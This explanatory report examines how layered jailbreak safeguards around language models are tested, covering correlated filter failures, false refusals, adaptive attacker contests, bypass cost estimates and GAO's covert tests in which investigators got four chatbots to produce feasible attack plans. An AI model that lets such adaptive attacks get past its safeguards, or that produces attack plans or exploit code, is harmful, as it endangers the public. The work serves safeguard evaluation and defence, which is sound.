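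The 60% prediction for the full stack counts every harmless request that at least one layer refused by itself. The full stack refused all of those and 23 more that no layer had refused alone. Luck cannot explain the extra false refusals, because the harmless requests and the refusal rate were the same in all three runs. Two of the safeguards change the request or its context instead of simply blocking it, and the altered text can trigger refusals in later layers. On 400 harmless requests from OR-Bench, the full stack refused 398.

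For a developer already using the guard model, adding the other six layers was a very poor tradeoff. It reduced the number of bypasses from 9 to 7 in 300 attempts, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and raised the false refusal rate from 26% to 83%.

Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the experiment with a second automated attacker that worked differently and evaluated only about 24 candidates per goal. It did much worse than the first attacker against every other safeguard, as expected given its smaller budget, but its bypass rate against the guard model was 19%, compared with 3% for the first attacker. A developer who had used only the first attacker would have greatly overestimated the protection provided by the guard model, which was the only layer that mattered.

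### How far the results carry over

The separate tests also overstated the safety of the six-layer stack on Llama 2. The stack let through 6.3% of attempts, compared with a predicted 1.3%. Unlike the same stack on Vicuna, it did no better than its best single layer, which let through 5.3%. The seven-layer stack let through none of 300 attempts, but it also refused every harmless request. Llama 2 refused half of the matched harmless requests even without safeguards, so no stack could have looked good on it.

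Both models are small and several generations old, each attack used a single message, and the grader's errors add noise to the smaller differences. The figures should not be applied to a commercial system. For instance, a stack that behaved like the one around Vicuna could not achieve the 0.05% refusal rate of Anthropic's production filters, even on ordinary requests.

The method is also limited because it can measure whether two layers fail together only if both sometimes fail. If a strong layer blocks nearly every attack, as the guard model did under the first attacker, the few misses provide very little evidence about correlation. Measuring correlated failure in the best current stacks would therefore take far more attempts, or much stronger attackers, than this experiment had.

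Some findings probably carry over because they don't depend on the model's age. Testing layers separately misses interactions between them, some goals are harder to achieve than others on any system, and a harmless request has to pass every layer before the user gets an answer.

### Stacks around newer models

Luo and Han (2026) report more favourable results in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*. They tested 15 safeguards separately and in combination, then tried the best stacks on two newer small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with 200 harmful goals. A pair of input filters cut the bypass rate by 90% on GPT-5.4-mini and 85% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A six-component stack spanning the input and output stages cut it by 100% and 96%, respectively.

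The larger stack refused more harmless requests. On the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest, neither model refused any without safeguards. The pair of filters refused 1.2%, and the six-component stack refused about 8%. The pair provided the first 85 or 90 percentage points of protection, while the larger stack added only a few more points and several times as many false refusals as the pair had.

These results also show correlated failure. On two older models, a pair of input filters left an average of about 18% of the original bypass rate, and a pair of output filters left about 16%. Multiplying these averages gives an expected 3% with both pairs in place, but 5.4% remained. This gap is much smaller than the one with Vicuna, probably because most of these filters were already effective.

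The attacks also explain part of the difference. Luo and Han chose attacks that worked well on models without safeguards, and the attackers did not prepare for the stack. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) likewise found that nearly every published attack they tried could be detected by at least one filter, and concluded that tests of bare models had probably overstated how well such attacks work in practice. But this result counts the best of several filters for each attack, while a developer has to choose a filter before knowing which attack will come. On one model, the same moderation filter missed 14% to 76% of the requests, depending on the attack.

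A stack that does well against existing attacks may do worse once attackers prepare for it. *STACK* (2025) reports that one stack had a bypass rate of 0% in ordinary tests, but attacks designed for it succeeded on 71% of goals.

### A gate that protected the wrong requests

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) describes a design that failed because of how its layers were connected. To avoid burdening ordinary users, the first version used a classifier, called a risk gate, to select the requests that needed protection. Requests classified as safe went straight to the model.

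The researchers tested the design with 300 harmful goals. The gate cleared 116 of the requests, and these accounted for 73% of the successful attacks on the design. A request that the gate cleared was about four times as likely to succeed as one it flagged. Improving the layers behind the gate could not have helped with the 116, because those layers never received them.

Gates can be a reasonable choice. The two-stage system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* escalates only about 5.5% of traffic, but its first stage can evaluate the answer as well as the request. For an earlier version, Anthropic set the first stage's threshold to escalate the vast majority of known attacks. With either design, testers need to measure the gate's miss rate separately.

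Bayoumi and colleagues removed the gate and applied two protections to every request. Input hardening adds instructions that tell the model how to treat the user's text and remind it of its safety obligations. An output check then has the same model reread its answer without the rest of the conversation, and replaces the answer with a refusal if it looks harmful. The researchers tested the design on two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

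| Fixed prompt set | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass rate, no safeguards | 34.0% | 21.7% |
| Bypass rate, one form of input hardening | 20.3% | 7.0% |
| Bypass rate, both forms of input hardening | 18.3% | 6.0% |
| Bypass rate, both forms and the output check | 9.7% | 4.0% |
| False refusal rate, no safeguards | 9.6% | 8.0% |
| False refusal rate, complete design | 19.6% | 25.6% |

The third row did not require another experiment. The researchers had saved every answer that the output check suppressed, and they graded those answers to find out what the system would have released without the check. Once one form of input hardening was in place, adding a second improved results by only one or two points. On Qwen, the output check then removed nearly half of the remaining bypasses.

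Bayoumi and colleagues argue that the two forms of hardening fail together because both depend on the model obeying an added instruction. They also report that, when the attacker had ten attempts per goal on Qwen, 73% of the goals achieved against one form could also be achieved against the other. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the attacker achieved 60% of all goals against the second form, so the overlap would have been 60% even if the failures were independent. The correlation between the failures is about 0.3. When the researchers repeated an attack on the undefended model, about a quarter of the outcomes changed, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.4 between runs. As with the safeguards around Vicuna, the overlap is no greater than two runs of the same attack would produce. The small gain from adding the second form is better evidence that the two are largely redundant.

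The output check also caused relatively few of the false refusals, 16 of 49 on Qwen and 4 of 64 on Llama. Input hardening caused the rest. Less input hardening might therefore give most of the protection with fewer false refusals, but the researchers did not test this.

The fixed prompt set made the complete design look much stronger than it was. With ten attempts per goal, the bypass rate rose from 9.7% to 45.0% on Qwen and from 4.0% to 11.7% on Llama. Allowing more attempts could also change the ranking of safeguards. On Llama, the bypass rates of two input-only safeguards rose from 7.0% to 31.3% and from 8.0% to 16.3%, so the one that had looked slightly better was the weaker of the two. The design's strength also depends on the model, because the output check relies on the model to recognise harm in its own answers. Qwen and Llama may differ in how well they do this.

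### Removing one layer at a time

The most direct way to find out what a layer contributes is to remove it and repeat the test. Removing the guard model from the seven-layer stack raised the bypass rate from 2% to 57%, while the false refusal rate barely changed. Testing only the complete stack could not have shown how much the low bypass rate depended on that layer.

For a small stack, testers can try every combination of layers. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) tests all seven combinations of three layers and reports the bypass rate and false alarm rate for each. Seven layers would have 127 combinations. With a larger stack, testers can instead test the bare model, each layer alone, the full stack, and the full stack with each layer removed in turn, which takes 16 configurations for seven layers.

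Removal tests can make a good layer look worthless. If a stack contains two similar filters, removing either one changes almost nothing because the other still catches the same requests, but removing both could let many harmful requests through. Testing each layer alone guards against this mistake, as does removing similar layers together.

Testers must also define what "removed" means. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) examines a security gateway for AI agents in which one stage receives only the cases passed on by earlier stages. Switching that stage off changed between 12 and 674 decisions, depending on how the researchers defined "off". The stage appears to have been blocking a great deal if the system automatically allows the cases it would have judged, but preventing false refusals if the system automatically blocks them. The paper recommends also replacing the stage with one that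 always gives the same verdict, to make the comparison explicit. For 16 of the 19 layered defences in the paper's sample, researchers measured the contribution of the parts by removing or isolating them, so the problem could affect many published results.

A smaller stack of defences sometimes works better than a larger one. *DefenseComposer* (2026) tested defences against malicious instructions hidden in the material that an agent reads. A stack of four defences and a smaller stack both had a bypass rate of 8.0% against attacks tailored to them, but the agent completed fewer legitimate tasks with the larger stack. In one case, the agent could finish a required transaction with any one of the four defences, but it produced a malformed command when all four were used together.

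### Recording what every layer does

Faults in stacked safeguards can go unnoticed. *The Price of Safety* (2026) describes an experiment that wrapped four defences for an agent's memory around one another. One of them could no longer reach the stored information and failed on every question. The researchers noticed because the program crashed, and they fixed the fault before the reported runs, but they warn that a silent failure could have passed for a valid result.

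A log of every layer's decision on every request would reveal such faults. It should record whether the layer ran, what it decided, and whether it changed the text. The log has gaps in normal operation because a request that the input filter blocks never reaches the model or the output filter. For a test, the developer can run every layer on every request and record each decision, while withholding the answer from the tester whenever the real stack would have blocked it.

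Testers can do much of the analysis from a complete log, without further runs. They can count the requests that two filters both missed, calculate the correlation between their misses, and see how many more requests would have got through without a particular filter. This works only for layers that allow or block requests. If a layer rewrites the request or changes how the model answers, removing it changes what the later layers see, so testers have to run the stack again without it. They also need new runs to find out what an attacker who had prepared for the smaller stack would achieve.

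Experiments should also test the bare model, running the same attack on it at least twice. The correlation between these runs serves as a control, and a pair of safeguards must exceed it before anyone concludes that they fail together. Two runs may not be enough. On Llama 2, Alotaibi and Ahmed found a control correlation of 0.50 after two runs, and no pair of safeguards exceeded it. After a third run, the average control correlation fell to 0.30, and eight pairs exceeded it.

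Evaluators should also run the matched harmless requests on every configuration, to show how much each layer reduces bypasses and how many false refusals it adds. Bayoumi and colleagues report the ratio between the two. On Qwen, with ten attempts per goal, the single safeguard that added the fewest false refusals lowered the bypass rate by 11.7 points for each point it added to the false refusal rate, compared with 2.9 points for the complete design. The first ratio is fragile because it rests on three extra refusals among 250 harmless prompts. A developer deciding whether to add another layer needs the marginal ratio. Moving from the strongest single safeguard to the complete design lowered the bypass rate from 56.7% to 45.0% and raised false refusals from 12.4% to 19.6%, a ratio of about 1.6. That trade-off might be good for a system that could help someone make a weapon but poor for a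 homework assistant.

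## Tests in which attackers adapt

Real attackers read a system's answer, change something and try again. People or programs that do this are called adaptive attackers, and they can concentrate on whatever seems weakest. A fixed prompt set doesn't change in response to the answers, so a good score on one, such as the 0% bypass rate in *STACK*, is weak evidence of how long the safeguards would last against adaptive attackers. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) treats safety under ordinary requests and robustness under attack as separate properties. A list of known attack techniques only partly measures robustness, because developers can train against the list.

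### Describing the attacker

The result of an adaptive test depends on the attacker as much as on the system, so a report has to describe both:

- **Access:** a programming interface makes thousands of automated attempts practical, and it may lack filters that the consumer app has.
- **Knowledge of the layers:** an attacker who can tell which layer blocked a request can work on that layer alone.
- **Skill:** a specialist may find in hours what a beginner never finds.
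- **Hours:** these should include time spent preparing and searching for other people's methods, as well as time in front of the system.
- **Money:** it pays for attempts, replacement accounts and methods that somebody else discovered.
- **Stopping rule:** testers may stop at the first bypass, at a set number of bypasses or when the budget runs out.

When measuring how long it takes to find a bypass, it is easy to neglect when unsuccessful testers stopped. Suppose two testers find a bypass after 10 and 20 hours, and eight others give up after 40 hours each. The successful testers averaged 15 hours, but the whole team spent 350 hours, or 175 hours per bypass. The other eight would each have needed more than 40 hours, so leaving them out makes the safeguards look much weaker than they are.

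Many of these tests look for a universal bypass, one method that works across most harmful goals in a domain. Someone planning a complicated attack needs many answers, so a method that works once may not help them much. Testers use different thresholds for "universal", which makes times and prices from different organisations hard to compare.

### Programs, specialists and crowds

Testers can search for bypasses with a program, hire specialists, hold an open contest or offer a bug bounty, which is a standing reward for reported bypasses.

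| Attackers | What the test can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automated search | Cost under a repeatable procedure, before and after an update | The program may never try the kind of attack that would work |
| Hired specialists | Time that skilled people need, including time to invent a method | A few people's talents can decide the result |
| Open contest | What a large and varied group can find in a set period | Participants choose where to spend their effort |
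| Bug bounty | New weaknesses that appear after release | The number of hours behind a lack of reports is usually unknown |

In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated technique that produces universal bypasses of the best-defended systems.

One valid report to a bounty program proves that a bypass exists, but a lack of reports might mean that nobody looked, or that someone found a bypass and did not report it. One reason not to report is that, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about the bypasses they discover. A developer who wants to use a bounty as evidence therefore needs to record how many people took part and roughly how long they spent.

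### Expert time to a universal bypass

AISI measures how long its own specialists need to find a universal bypass. It counts a bypass as strong if the answers it produces are nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. Getting past the safeguards against biological misuse took 10 minutes of expert time on one and more than 7 hours on the other, about 40 times as long.

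The two times measure slightly different things, because the expert in the 10-minute case found and applied a weakness that was already public, while the expert in the other case had to develop a new method. If somebody published that method, the next attacker might also need only minutes. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than 7 hours to develop a similar attack, but a novice could skip that work by copying an existing one.

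The comparison also covers only biology, which developers defend especially well. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the website of the research nonprofit FAR.AI, reports that one model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. A developer that advertised only the 5-hour figure would give a poor picture of the model's other defenses.

AISI found that a model's robustness was only weakly related to its capability. In data from a public attack contest, scores on a test of scientific knowledge explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much developers invest in their defences.

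The December 2025 figures appear to be the latest AISI has published on how long experts take to find a universal bypass. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the same team later got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. That result is not comparable with the earlier figures, because it concerns a different kind of harm and the method may not have worked across most goals.

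By December 2025, AISI had found a universal bypass in every system it had tested. Safeguards that take 40 times as long to defeat are clearly better, but 7 hours of skilled work is still a small part of a project that lasts months.

### FAR.AI's price list

Expert time is expensive to measure and varies between experts. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) instead estimated the dollar cost of finding a universal bypass with FAR.AI's automated toolkit. They collected 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tested 1,000 combinations drawn at random and 500 chosen by one experienced tester.

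The harmful goals covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and hacking threats. Timm and colleagues first tested each combination on eight goals in each domain. Combinations that worked on at least half moved on to 24 new goals, and those that again worked on half moved on to the full set of 72. They called a bypass universal if it worked on at least 75% of a domain's 72 goals.

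| Result, July 2026 | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal bypasses in 1,000 random combinations | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal bypasses in 500 chosen combinations | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average spending per bypass, random search | $58 | $278 | none found | none found |
| Modelled cost of one bypass, biology | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
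| Modelled cost of one bypass, other domains | $102–206 | $307–581 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

The figures of $58 and $278 are total spending divided by the number of universal bypasses found, so they are not quite what an attacker would pay. An attacker may need only one bypass, has to confirm that it works reliably, and gains little from a second that is nearly the same. To account for this, the modelled cost assumes that the attacker tries combinations one at a time, drops the unpromising ones early and stops at the first that passes a longer test.

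The choice of measure can change which domain looks weakest. Grok 4.5 was cheapest to break on hacking when measured by average spending, at $24. But hacking had the highest modelled cost, at $206, of the four domains in which random search found any bypasses. Many of the hacking bypasses were presumably variations on the same ideas.

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes $58 as enough for an attack that worked on Grok 4.5 in every domain. The full results don't support this, because neither search found a universal biology bypass on that model. The $58 is an average over bypasses that were universal in at least one domain.

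Unlike the other figures, $14,200 is a lower limit on the cost of one kind of search, and it doesn't estimate the cost of breaking Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues calculated it with the rule of three: if 1,000 random combinations produce no universal bypass, the share that would work is probably below 0.3%, so a random search would probably need at least a few hundred more tries on average. They got the same figure wherever they found no universal bypass, including biology for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Testing twice as many combinations without success would have roughly doubled it.

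### What surviving predefined attacks shows

FAR.AI wrote every combination, including any follow-up message, before the test and did not change it in response to the models' answers. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive methods because running them for so many combinations and goals would have cost too much. They note that such methods can be particularly effective against the most robust systems, where predefined attacks tend to stop making progress. The omission therefore matters most for the two models with the best results. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, acknowledged in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the leaderboard was deliberately not the hardest possible test.

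Skill made a large difference even without adaptation. On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random combinations were universal bypasses, compared with 77% of those the experienced tester chose. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 1.8% and 46%. An attacker with that tester's judgement would need far fewer attempts than the dollar figures suggest.

Surviving the test is still informative. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all 500 chosen combinations, while the same combinations broke the other two models hundreds of times. Timm and colleagues also ran the first round on the two surviving models at a lower reasoning setting, which usually makes a model easier to break. An attacker who relies on combining public techniques would probably do much better to choose another model. But even with an upper limit of 0.3%, the more than 100 million possible combinations could include roughly 300,000 untested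 universal bypasses, and the limit doesn't apply to attacks that the toolkit can't build.

The grader may have missed some successful attacks. On 600 answers that people had labelled, it wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones and missed 23.6% of the bypasses. In biology it missed 33% of the bypasses (20 of 60). If that rate applied to a biology attack that worked on every goal, the grader would record success on about 67% of the goals on average, below the 75% needed to count as universal. These misses cannot fully explain the zeros in biology, because the chosen combinations produced ten universal biology bypasses on the older Grok 4.3. But it may have been considerably harder for an attack to count as universal in biology than in hacking, where the grader missed only 11% of the bypasses.

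The prices cover the attempts but not the labour of building the toolkit or the accounts that an ordinary customer might lose along the way. Timm and colleagues checked that the answers were specific and relevant but not that they were accurate, so some of the answers obtained at these prices may be wrong.

The ranking of the models is still fairly solid. When Timm and colleagues varied the main assumptions of the cost model, the order stayed the same, although the dollar amounts changed. Predefined attacks were already enough against Grok 4.5, so there is no need to know how an adaptive attacker would do against it.

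### Gray Swan's contests

In contests, unlike in FAR.AI's test, people learn from each answer. Gray Swan has held 19 contests since September 2024, with 8.5 million conversations and 147 models in total. Participants don't know which model they are attacking. The contests involve different tasks, so their totals shouldn't be combined or compared directly.

| Contest | Scale | Result |
|---|---|---|
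| Agent challenge with AISI, March–April 2025 | 1.8 million attempts on 22 models | 62,000 successful breaks |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, reported March 2026 | 464 people and over 272,000 attacks on 13 models | No model withstood every attack |
| Hazard Hunt, November 2026 | 24 models | From 0.3% to 11.4% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model |

Gray Swan's 2025 agent challenge offered $171,800 in prizes for getting AI agents to carry out 44 harmful behaviours, and about 3.4% of attempts succeeded (Gray Swan, 2025). Gray Swan's *Latest News* describes a second contest, which tested attacks that hide malicious instructions in material an agent reads. These attacks can succeed without the user asking for anything harmful.

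Gray Swan's tracker shows totals of 4,508 participants, 5.7 million attempts and 157,308 breaks next to the Hazard Hunt results. These totals may belong to another contest, since they cover 26 models and Hazard Hunt lists 24. Only 1,179 of the participants, about a quarter, broke any model. A developer who hired a few testers from such a group could easily get people who would find nothing.

A contest's break rate is a poor estimate of the risk from one attacker. Participants go where prizes seem easiest to win, and some submit the same successful idea many times. Larger prizes may attract more skilled people, so a model could have a higher break rate in a later contest without being weaker. Gray Swan's largest prize pool so far was $300,000, for a challenge it announced in October 2026.

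Contests are also a source of material for other tests. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, helped design the analysis of one contest and receives data on the attacks that participants submitted. In November 2026 Gray Swan reported, from its contest-based benchmarks, the chance that a single attempt would break the safeguards:

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
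|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These attacks were adaptive when people invented them, but the benchmark reuses them as a fixed set without adjusting them to the new model. Zou (2025), in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, reports that between 15% and 50% of the attacks in Gray Swan's agent testing also worked on other models. An attacker who can adapt to a new model would probably exceed these rates even on the first attempt, and repeated attempts would raise the rate further.

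The benchmarks and contests therefore complement each other. A private benchmark compares models more fairly because it runs the same attacks on each one. A contest shows what people can do to the newest models, but it tests them less evenly.

### Anthropic's classifiers under attack

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, the filters around its Claude models, have undergone several large tests. The results show that the outcome can depend heavily on the classifier version, who the attackers are and how many hours they spend.

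For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic ran a bug bounty on a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for one method that would get it to answer ten forbidden questions. None of the 183 participants found one in an estimated 3,000 hours of combined effort. But this result applied to a prototype that refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power to be practical.

Anthropic then improved the filters and opened a demonstration to the public in February 2025. 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions of increasing difficulty. Four participants completed all eight, one of them with a universal bypass.

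The newer filters in *Constitutional Classifiers++* did better. In 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious weakness, but no method that made the protected model answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model. The newer filters also refused few ordinary requests, whereas the prototype had refused many.

The absence of a universal bypass in 1,700 hours of testing is weak evidence that the newer version is harder to break than the one in the public demonstration. If testers had been finding universal bypasses at the demonstration's rate of one per 3,700 hours, they would still have found none in 1,700 hours about 63% of the time. The single serious weakness found in 198,000 attempts is more informative, although the tests used different people and rules.

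FAR.AI's results add some independent support, since it found no universal bypass of Claude Fable 5 in 1,500 predefined attacks. Timm and colleagues attribute the strength of the best safeguards to more than a year of repeated testing and improvement. That seems plausible, and it also means that each result for these filters applies to the version tested.

### From effort to risk

A developer with an accurate figure for the time or money a bypass takes must still decide whether that is enough to deter attackers. Seven hours might deter someone who wants help with a small fraud but hardly matter to someone prepared to spend a year. Clymer and colleagues set out a way to connect the figure to this decision in their safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. Their safety case applies to novices with less than $30,000 whose projects last more than two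 weeks.

Each tester produces an effort curve, which shows how many harmful requests the tester has fulfilled after each hour spent evading the safeguards. The developer combines the curves, adds time for account bans and extrapolates. A separate model then estimates the yearly harm:

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempted attacks a year, *D* is the average damage from a successful one, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who spends *t* hours, and *f*(*t*) describes how many hours attackers are willing to spend. The developer calculates *R* without the assistant and again with the protected assistant. The difference is the risk that the assistant adds, which Clymer and colleagues call uplift.

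The effort curve enters through *p*(*t*). Suppose an attacker makes *Q* requests an hour with an unprotected assistant, and evading the safeguards for *r* requests takes *E*(*r*) hours. The attacker makes the same progress as before but needs more time:

*p*(protected, *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*(unprotected, *r*/*Q*)

In this invented example, attackers attempt 50 attacks a year, a successful attack does $100 million of damage, and an attacker makes one request for every two hours of work. One set of safeguards adds four hours of work to each request. Another takes 200 hours to defeat, after which the attacker has a universal bypass and the model answers every request. The percentages are chances of success.

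| Hours invested | Share of attackers | No assistant | No safeguards | 4 hours per request | 200 hours once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 300 | 20% | 0.5% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| 900 | 10% | 2% | 20% | 5% | 15% |
| Expected yearly damage | | $15 million | $185 million | $35 million | $85 million |

The first safeguards leave an added risk of $20 million a year and the second leave $70 million. If the developer had set a threshold of $30 million, it could release only the first system. A test that ended after 50 fulfilled requests would have shown no difference between the two, because reaching that point took the attacker 200 hours with each. The time to a first universal bypass is useful to measure, but the release decision depends on what happens after that bypass.

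The developer in the safety case does not release a system whose estimated risk exceeds the threshold. If later tests suggest that risk will cross the threshold, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. To check whether responding within a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal bypass that the developer cannot fix. With their example numbers, risk took three months to cross the threshold because attackers still needed time to carry out their projects.

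They call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and the AI Security Institute, which worked on it, presents it as one possible path. Experts have to estimate almost everything except the effort curve. If they estimate a tenth of the true number of attempted attacks, the estimated risk will also be ten times too low, however carefully the testers worked.

### Unlike attackers and shared bypasses

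The calculation is cautious only if the testers do at least as well as real attackers. Clymer and colleagues therefore want testers who are more skilled on average than novices and who earn large payments for success. The testers should hold no shares in the company, which might give them a reason to fail. They may also search the internet and black markets for bypasses, as an attacker would.

Specialists probably find bypasses faster than most novices, so using their times would overstate the risk from attackers who work alone. But once people share what they find, the average attacker's skill hardly matters. The relevant time is how long it takes the best of thousands of people to find a method and everyone else to hear of it. In Anthropic's public demonstration, one participant found a universal bypass, and publishing it would have saved the others the effort of finding their own.

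People clearly share bypass techniques. AISI's 10-minute result relied on a public weakness, and FAR.AI took most of its techniques from published papers, code collections and online communities. In the invented example, publishing the universal bypass would cut the 200 hours to almost nothing, and the expected damage would return to about $185 million until the developer fixed the weakness.

Clymer and colleagues allow for this through continued testing and the simulated sudden bypass, but two of their assumptions look optimistic. In the simulation, they assume that a released bypass does not change the number of attempted attacks, but publicity could attract people who would otherwise not have tried, and risk would then cross the threshold sooner. They also assume that attacks take a long time. If one answer were enough to shut down the hospital's network, a month would be far too slow.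 Clymer and colleagues acknowledge this and leave fast-moving harms as an open problem.

A bounty could provide an early warning. The developer in the safety case offers cash for bypasses and buys them on black markets when the price falls to what a novice might pay. A falling price would suggest that bypasses are becoming easier to find or more widely available. This works only if the developer hears about the offers and the sellers are willing to sell to it.

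### When a search finds nothing

The obvious objection to all these tests is that failing to find a bypass proves very little. AISI has found universal bypasses in systems with strong defences, so it is reasonable to assume that the next system has one too. On this view, a developer who spends thousands of hours on unsuccessful attacks learns mostly how skilled its testers are.

The objection is correct that testing cannot prove a system has no bypass, so test results cannot support a claim that the system is secure. But a developer deciding whether to release a system rarely needs that proof, as long as it knows whether the attackers it is worried about would find a bypass before giving up, and how much damage they could do before it responds.

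An unsuccessful search can put a lower limit on the average time needed to find a universal bypass. If testers find them at a constant average rate, finding none in 1,700 hours means that the average is probably at least 570 hours of similar work. This follows from the rule of three, with hours in place of attempts. At that rate, a lone novice who would give up after 100 hours has a fairly small chance of success. A thousand people who each spend an evening searching would together spend several times 570 hours, so the result offers little reassurance if they share what they find.

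The weak point is the assumption that attackers find bypasses at a constant rate. People learn from failure, new techniques appear, and a more capable AI model may search faster than the people who ran the original test. Safeguards that were bypassed in 10 minutes will stay weak unless the developer changes them, but a measured time of 570 hours could suddenly become out of date. Developers should therefore treat long times as provisional and decide before release how short a time would make them restrict access.

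## Evidence from systems in public use

Tests that a developer arranges rarely show how its account monitoring works when nobody expects a test. In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, posed as ordinary customers of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. They needed less than 12 hours on each platform to obtain a terrorist attack plan that GAO judged feasible.

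### GAO's covert tests

Senator Maggie Hassan asked GAO how people could misuse commercial AI tools. GAO chose two scenarios, a bomb attack meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It tested each platform once, on one randomly assigned scenario, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

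The results, released in November, were similar on all four platforms. GAO's public summary, *Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the prompts triggered safeguards every time, such as refusals, text removal or account suspensions. The investigators bypassed these safeguards with common techniques.

*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the full report, gives more detail about the attackers that GAO simulated. The investigators used individual accounts and posed as people with limited knowledge of AI. They allowed themselves up to 24 working hours per platform and paid for three subscriptions. They began with prewritten prompts from NIST, the research organisation MITRE and academic studies. These failed on all four platforms, so a test limited to a fixed prompt set would have recorded four passes. The investigators then adapted to each system's answers and succeeded.

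GAO called a plan viable if a person could probably carry it out. To judge this, the investigators consulted specialists, including a bomb squad commander, and visited some of the suggested locations. They did not build anything and could not check every step. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that the investigators also found mistakes, such as roads in the wrong place. A plan that GAO called viable could therefore still contain errors or fail.

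### Why the tests give no rate or ranking

GAO's results show that the safeguards on all four platforms could fail in spring 2026, but not how often such an attempt would succeed. One success is weak evidence of a platform's rate, because a single test could succeed even if a team like GAO's succeeded in only 5% of tests there.

Pooling the tests helps somewhat. If each had the same chance of success, the probability of all four succeeding would be below 5% unless that chance was above about 47%. This figure would apply only to investigators as skilled and persistent as GAO's, pursuing similar goals. It doesn't measure the share of harmful requests that get through or of ordinary users who could succeed.

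Failure rates also depend on whether evaluators count single responses or whole conversations. Brinsa reports that OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses to GAO and found that three (0.9%) fell short of its current policy, yet GAO reached its goal. Both results can be right. OpenAI and GAO may have used different standards, and a plan can consist largely of answers that look acceptable one at a time. Graders who read single answers should therefore also read whole conversations.

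Refusals were also common. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), Kevin Walsh of GAO said that one company had sorted more than 300 of the agency's prompts into three roughly equal groups: harmless answers, refusals and redirections towards something less harmful. The investigators still got what they wanted, even though about two thirds of the prompts were refused or redirected.

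GAO did not disclose which platform produced which plan, but the names would not have made a ranking possible, because each of the four platforms faced one scenario once and all of them failed. Anthropic objected to the comparison between models, as FedScoop reports, and told GAO that it could not verify the findings. The objection to a comparison is fair, but it doesn't weaken the finding that all four systems could fail.

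GAO's times are also hard to compare with AISI's expert times, because GAO measured how long it took to get a plan for one attack, while AISI measures how long it takes to find a universal bypass.

### When the information is already public

GAO acknowledges that the information in the plans was not new, but the platforms assembled it within hours. GAO says this work would otherwise take weeks or months.

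The bypasses are less serious than if the systems had revealed something secret, because a determined planner could have found the same material elsewhere. But the time needed to carry out a plan is also an obstacle. In Clymer and colleagues' risk calculation, an attacker's chance of success depends on the hours available. An assistant that saves weeks of work can therefore add risk without revealing anything new, since some people who would have given up may now finish a plan.

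The added risk is uncertain. All four tests used an AI platform, so none measured how long the same investigators would have needed with a search engine. A novice would also have to spot mistakes in a plan without help from a bomb squad commander. A better test would give two matched groups the same task, one with the assistant and one without, and have specialists grade both sets of plans blind.

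### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A dispute over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 also centred on what a bypass adds to existing tools. Anthropic released the model on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that testers from the company, the US government, the UK's AISI and private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch without finding a universal bypass.

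Researchers at Amazon found a narrower bypass. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. After the US government learned of their report, it applied export controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

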